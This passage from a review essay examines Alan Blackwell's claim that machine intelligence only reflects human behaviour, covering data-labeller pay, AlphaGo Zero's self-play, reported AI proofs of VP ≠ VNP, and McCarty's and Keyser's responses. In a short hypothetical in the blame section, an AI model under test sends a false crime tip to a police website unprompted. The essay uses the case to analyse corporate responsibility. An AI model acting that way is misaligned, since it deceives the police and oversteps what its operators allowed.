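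Pay elsewhere can be much lower. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports a survey of 57 women and 77 men who did data work, 120 of whom did labelling. Fifteen respondents earned less than $50 a month from data work, and another 12 earned between $50 and $100. These monthly totals reflect short hours as well as low rates.

*Data Work in Egypt* (2026), a survey of about 680 workers, found that they spent an average of 12.3 hours a week on platforms, yet three-quarters depended on platforms to pay their bills. Sixty per cent had a science or technical degree, which doesn't match the common picture of data workers as unskilled.

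Blackwell's "pennies" fairly describes many fees per task. It also fits the estimated median wage of $1.77 an hour on Mechanical Turk, which Senator Wyden's office cites in *Wyden, Colleagues Demand Answers from AI Companies*. It is less accurate for the American contractors of 2025, whose wages were low but several times as much. Some labellers earn nothing. Blackwell mentions Facebook users who tag their holiday photographs, and Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* adds that users who check or improve an AI system's outputs usually do so for free.

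Developers now also ask specialists to write model answers in their own fields. This should produce better labels, but credentials do not guarantee them. In the American survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those given an estimated time per task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. Contract work also does not always pay specialist rates. The median for independent contractors was about $21 an hour.

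Other labels come from language models, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge. Сизов (2026), in *Amazon припинить приймати нових клієнтів для Mechanical Turk*, cites a 2023 analysis that found that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to do their tasks. The analysis covered only one task, summarising text, which such models do easily, so the share may have been lower for labelling photographs. Developers also openly use models as judges, with written instructions on which of two answers to prefer. People still write those instructions and produced the text and choices that trained the judge, but they may never see the answers it labels.

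Nobody outside the companies can say how much labelling each group now does. AWU-CWA and TechEquity could not find enough public information even to determine the size of the global workforce. In some fields, developers can do much of the training without labellers because a program can check the answers by rule, for example the result of a game of Go or a formal mathematical proof.

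## Whether machine intelligence is only human behaviour repeated

Training without labellers is a problem for Blackwell because his conclusion makes no exception for it. He writes that the "intelligent" behaviour of machines is "no more than human behavior reflected back to us". He compares a computer producing text or music to a television showing a Beethoven concert from the Albert Hall. The orchestra interprets Beethoven, and the television only transmits and filters the result.

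The television comparison suits Google's answer about Juliet, which a person wrote and Google delivered. It works less well for programs that combine the words of many writers, which Blackwell also discusses. Unlike a television, which can only broadcast a concert that someone played, a language model can produce a sentence that nobody has written. The word "filtering" allows for some change, but Blackwell doesn't say how much change would make the output new.

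### Robots that turn on their makers

In his conclusion, Blackwell responds to predictions that computers will soon act in their own interests and threaten the human race. He thinks these fears come more from fiction than from engineering. Pygmalion falls in love with the statue he carved, and Frankenstein's creature destroys its maker's life. In such stories the inventor takes a power that belongs to nature or God, the creation acquires a will, and punishment follows. The creations are often female, and Blackwell notes that even Turing first described his test as a game in which a man imitates a woman.

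"The Singularity" refers to a moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and grows explosively. Blackwell credits the idea to the science fiction author Vernor Vinge. On this reading, it is the same story on a larger scale, and Blackwell calls it "the ultimate sexy robot that betrays us all".

A fear can come from fiction and still be justified, just as a statistical method can have links to eugenics and still work. Vinge wrote novels, but Blackwell cites his paper for a 1993 NASA symposium, and whether its prediction is right depends on what machines turn out to do. Keyser also doubts the Singularity, but for a better reason. He calls it an oversimplified extrapolation of current trends, with no physical model behind it, unlike forecasts of nuclear war, plague or global warming. He sees nothing inherently sexual or retributive in the idea. Unlike Blackwell, he also accepts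 that the power of AI could grow to a risky degree without becoming infinite.

Blackwell does worry that people will lower their standards. If the Turing Test is a competition, he writes, the easiest way to win it is to make humans more stupid. He takes this point from Harry Collins, who warned against surrendering to computers that don't understand what people say.

How reassuring Blackwell's conclusion is depends on how we read "no more than". He may mean that machines get their abilities from people, but in that case they could still become better than people at almost everything. To rule out superhuman AI, he needs the much stronger claim that machines can only do what people have already done.

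### The program that learned without human games

The essay contains a counterexample to the stronger claim. Blackwell explains that a game program can improve by playing huge numbers of games against itself, a method called self-play. He doesn't return to this example when he draws his conclusion.

He also cites two headlines from October 2017 as examples of anxiety about superhuman machines, and presents them as reactions to events such as AlphaGo's victory over the human world champion. One, "Stunning AI breakthrough takes us one step closer to the singularity", is from a Gizmodo article about a different program, AlphaGo Zero, which had just beaten the earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. The other is from a *Financial Times* column published a week later, so it may well have been about the same program. Blackwell's workshop draft dates from May 2017, before AlphaGo Zero was public, but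 he knew about the program when he revised the text.

The original AlphaGo fits Blackwell's argument much better than AlphaGo Zero does, because it began by learning from thousands of games between human players. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new program skipped this step. It started with an untrained neural network (a program with many adjustable numbers) and at first played at random. Before each move, a search program used the network to look ahead and compare possible moves. The developers then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the eventual winner. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

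The program is still trained on an objective function. The one in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the scientific paper on the program, combines two penalties of the kinds described earlier: a squared error for the predicted winner and a logarithmic penalty for the predicted moves. Suppose the network rates a position at 0.2, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss and 1 a certain win, and the player goes on to win. The squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. A rating of 0.9 would have given an error of 0.01. The "right answer" of 1 came from the result of a game between two copies of the program, so no person supplied a label.

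After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero had reached the level at which it won 100–0. It rediscovered much of what human players knew and also found corner opening sequences that DeepMind's spokesperson told Scientific American "were previously unknown". The computer scientist Satinder Singh explained the advantage to Quanta Magazine (2017), saying that a program that learns to imitate humans can at best imitate them.

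Blackwell could correctly reply that people invented Go, decided what counts as winning and wrote the learning program. But whoever devised the rules did not thereby play every game, and we don't usually describe a champion's best move as the inventor's behaviour reflected back.

Blackwell could argue more convincingly that Go is unusual. Nick Hynes, then a graduate student at MIT, told Gizmodo that the method worked because the program had all the rules and could predict exactly what each action would do. Nobody has such a complete model of a hospital ward or a busy street. It was therefore reasonable in 2019 to treat self-play as an exception, although "no more than" was already too strong.

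### A proof that nobody had written

Mathematics is a harder test of Blackwell's argument than Go because it is open-ended, and a language model that does mathematics has learned from human writing. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The Czech news report *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (miho, 2026) describes the two proofs as independent.

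Valiant's conjecture is about how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs. For a square table with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2. The permanent uses a plus sign instead, giving 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, each expression written out in full has about 2.4 quintillion terms. The determinant has a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. VP is the class of problems with such efficient methods, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. The proofs establish that the two classes differ, so for ordinary numbers the steps needed to calculate a permanent grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

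Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced a formal version of about 73,000 lines for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI's proof also has a formal version. 张 (2026) reports in the Chinese newspaper article *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques.

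In this case, it is hard to identify the human behaviour being repeated. Mathematicians had wanted a proof for 47 years, and there was none to copy. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects each step by rule, so the proof's success did not depend on pleasing a human judge.

The best defence of Blackwell is that people supplied nearly everything the models started from. Valiant stated the problem, other mathematicians wrote the papers the models learned from, programmers built Lean, and employees of the two companies chose what to work on. 张 notes that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. The overlap might come from the models having learned the same human mathematics, or from the nature of the problem.

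This defence shows that the models depended on people, but mathematicians also learn from other people's papers and often work on other people's problems. If that dependence makes Claude's proof a reflection, most human proofs are reflections too, and the word no longer distinguishes machines from people. Blackwell came close to this difficulty in his 2024 draft. He noted information theorists' view that a brain, like any physical information system, can only transform what has gone into it, and added that human science has always drawn on past scholarship.

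Blackwell's complaint about credit holds up much better. Anthropic's paper names Claude as its only author, although Blackwell reported in 2024 that most major academic publishers had agreed not to accept an AI as an author. The byline omits the people who prepared the training data and the mathematicians whose methods the model absorbed. The credit can be incomplete even if the proof is new.

### Who is to blame?

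Blackwell makes a separate claim about blame. He observes that companies give their software people's names, such as Alexa and Siri, and that journalists ask whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit babies or pensioners. On his account, such habits could help the makers say after an accident that "no-body did it".

This claim could be right even if the mirror comparison is wrong. Employers often have to pay for harm that their employees cause at work, even though employees have minds of their own. A company could likewise be responsible for a machine whose behaviour was entirely new. And a company whose machine only repeated other people's words might still try to blame those people.

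A hypothetical case helps distinguish the two claims. Suppose a company is testing an AI model, and the model sends a false tip about a crime to a police website without being asked.

Human writing helps explain how the model could compose a plausible tip. But nobody wrote this tip for the model to pass on, and nobody at the company wanted it sent. The mirror comparison therefore explains the model's skill better than its action.

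The company could still be at fault even if nobody intended what the model did. The police could ask why its staff had let the model reach real websites during a test, and how long they took to notice what it had done. But after a fatal accident, with a large sum at stake, the company's lawyers would have more reason to use the defence that Blackwell fears.

Blackwell also remarks that talk of "an artificial intelligence" seems to imply some kind of legal personhood, although no court can try an algorithm. If lawmakers did make AI systems legal persons, that could obscure the responsibility of the people behind them. Blackwell's main worry is that marketing and journalism can do this without any change in the law. The legal worry is easier to assess because companies are already legal persons, and their shareholders usually don't have to pay their debts. If an AI system became a legal person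 with no money of its own, the people it harmed might have nobody to collect from. Lawmakers could prevent that by requiring insurance or keeping the makers liable, so personhood wouldn't have to end human responsibility, but it would give companies a new way to limit it.

### McCarty, Keyser and the editors

The fullest alternative to Blackwell's view is the next chapter of the same book, by Willard McCarty, a scholar of digital humanities, the use of computing to study subjects such as literature and history. McCarty asks readers to imagine a fully developed AI as "a new kind of being", neither servant nor master, and to consider how they would try to understand it in conversation. He compares the meeting to an encounter between cultures. He concludes that AI is not "a reflection of ourselves, but an emergent manifestation of ourselves differently constituted".

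McCarty's reasons come from the early history of computing. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's proposed Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. A century later, Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann pointed out that a stored program can change course in response to its own results, and can even rewrite its own instructions. People still write the program, but they may not foresee what it will do. McCarty quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who thought it undoubtedly true that computers do only what people program them to do, but added that this "supports none of the implications that are commonly drawn from it". The same could be said of Blackwell's observation that machine intelligence comes from people.

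McCarty discusses AlphaGo Zero and reads its unfamiliar moves as a sign of a different kind of intelligence, which he thinks matters more than whether it is superhuman. That describes the program better than "reflected back" does. But playing Go in a new way doesn't make a program someone to talk to, and McCarty assumes that the conversational AI he wants to meet exists instead of showing that it does. He also says little about who pays for such machines or who labels their data. His chapter cites earlier work by Blackwell but doesn't respond to this essay.

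Keyser reviews the two chapters together and would rather call AIs "cyborgs", because he wants a word for something that depends on modern Western culture yet seems deeply separated from it. The choice is odd, since a cyborg is normally part living body and part machine, but it suits Blackwell's argument in one way, because Keyser agrees that the subjectivity inside such a system consists of the judgments of the people who labelled its data. He is less impressed by the strangeness that McCarty describes, and suggests that talking to an AI would differ only in degree from trying to understand other people.

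Keyser also questions whether computing can teach anthropologists much about multiple ontologies. He says programmers invent categories to organise a particular program or set of data, and some programs don't use such hierarchies. He makes this point against McCarty, but it also weakens the editors' suggestion that AI engineers invent ontologies as part of their job, because a programmer who sorts customers into "active" and "inactive" has not proposed a new account of what exists.

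In their epilogue, Lloyd and Vilaça cite both Blackwell and McCarty in a passage on politics, where they describe the "often overhyped debates" about AI as a danger to our understanding of rationality and of what makes humans human. They don't mention anywhere in the epilogue that Blackwell and McCarty disagree. They also leave the crowdworkers out of the passage, although the workers' low pay and lack of credit are the most directly political part of Blackwell's argument.

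Beyond this small circle, the essay seems to have had little influence on anthropology. Emanuel Moss's 2021 anthropology dissertation is also called "The Objective Function", but the phrase is a standard technical term, so the shared title doesn't show that Moss took it from Blackwell. No published debate has developed over the claim that machine intelligence is a reflection. This may be partly because the essay appeared in a special issue mostly about Amazonia and ancient mathematics, where few people looking for work on AI would have found it.

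### Blackwell after 2019

Blackwell kept developing the argument. For the second workshop in the series, he planned an ethnographic study of AI with computer scientists in Africa, which would supply some of the fieldwork missing from the 2019 essay. By the fourth workshop, in 2024, chatbots had changed the discussion, and Blackwell wrote that recent advances had "largely met" Turing's challenge because a machine's output could be hard to distinguish from online conversation with a person.

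Blackwell still traced the machine's abilities to people. He argued that companies had built language models from social media, research papers and Wikipedia, and were promoting the models as if they had written the material the companies had taken. But he now called the models "immense extrapolators", trained on the traces of human actions, which is a better description than a mirror or a television. An extrapolator depends on the data it is given but can produce something that isn't in it, as when a program continues the series 2, 4, 6 with 8.

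The 2024 draft describes a hidden worker behind one of Blackwell's own articles. After writing a blog post about AI and bullshit, he asked Claude to turn it into a more scholarly article for a science policy newsletter. A human copy editor then made more than 100 changes. Blackwell, the credited author, admitted that the anonymous editor had spent more time on the piece than he had.

Blackwell's book *Moral Codes*, also published in 2024, proposes an alternative to building machines that imitate people. He argues that the world needs less AI and better programming languages, so that more people can tell computers exactly what they want. The "moral" in the title stands for "more open representations" and "access to learning".
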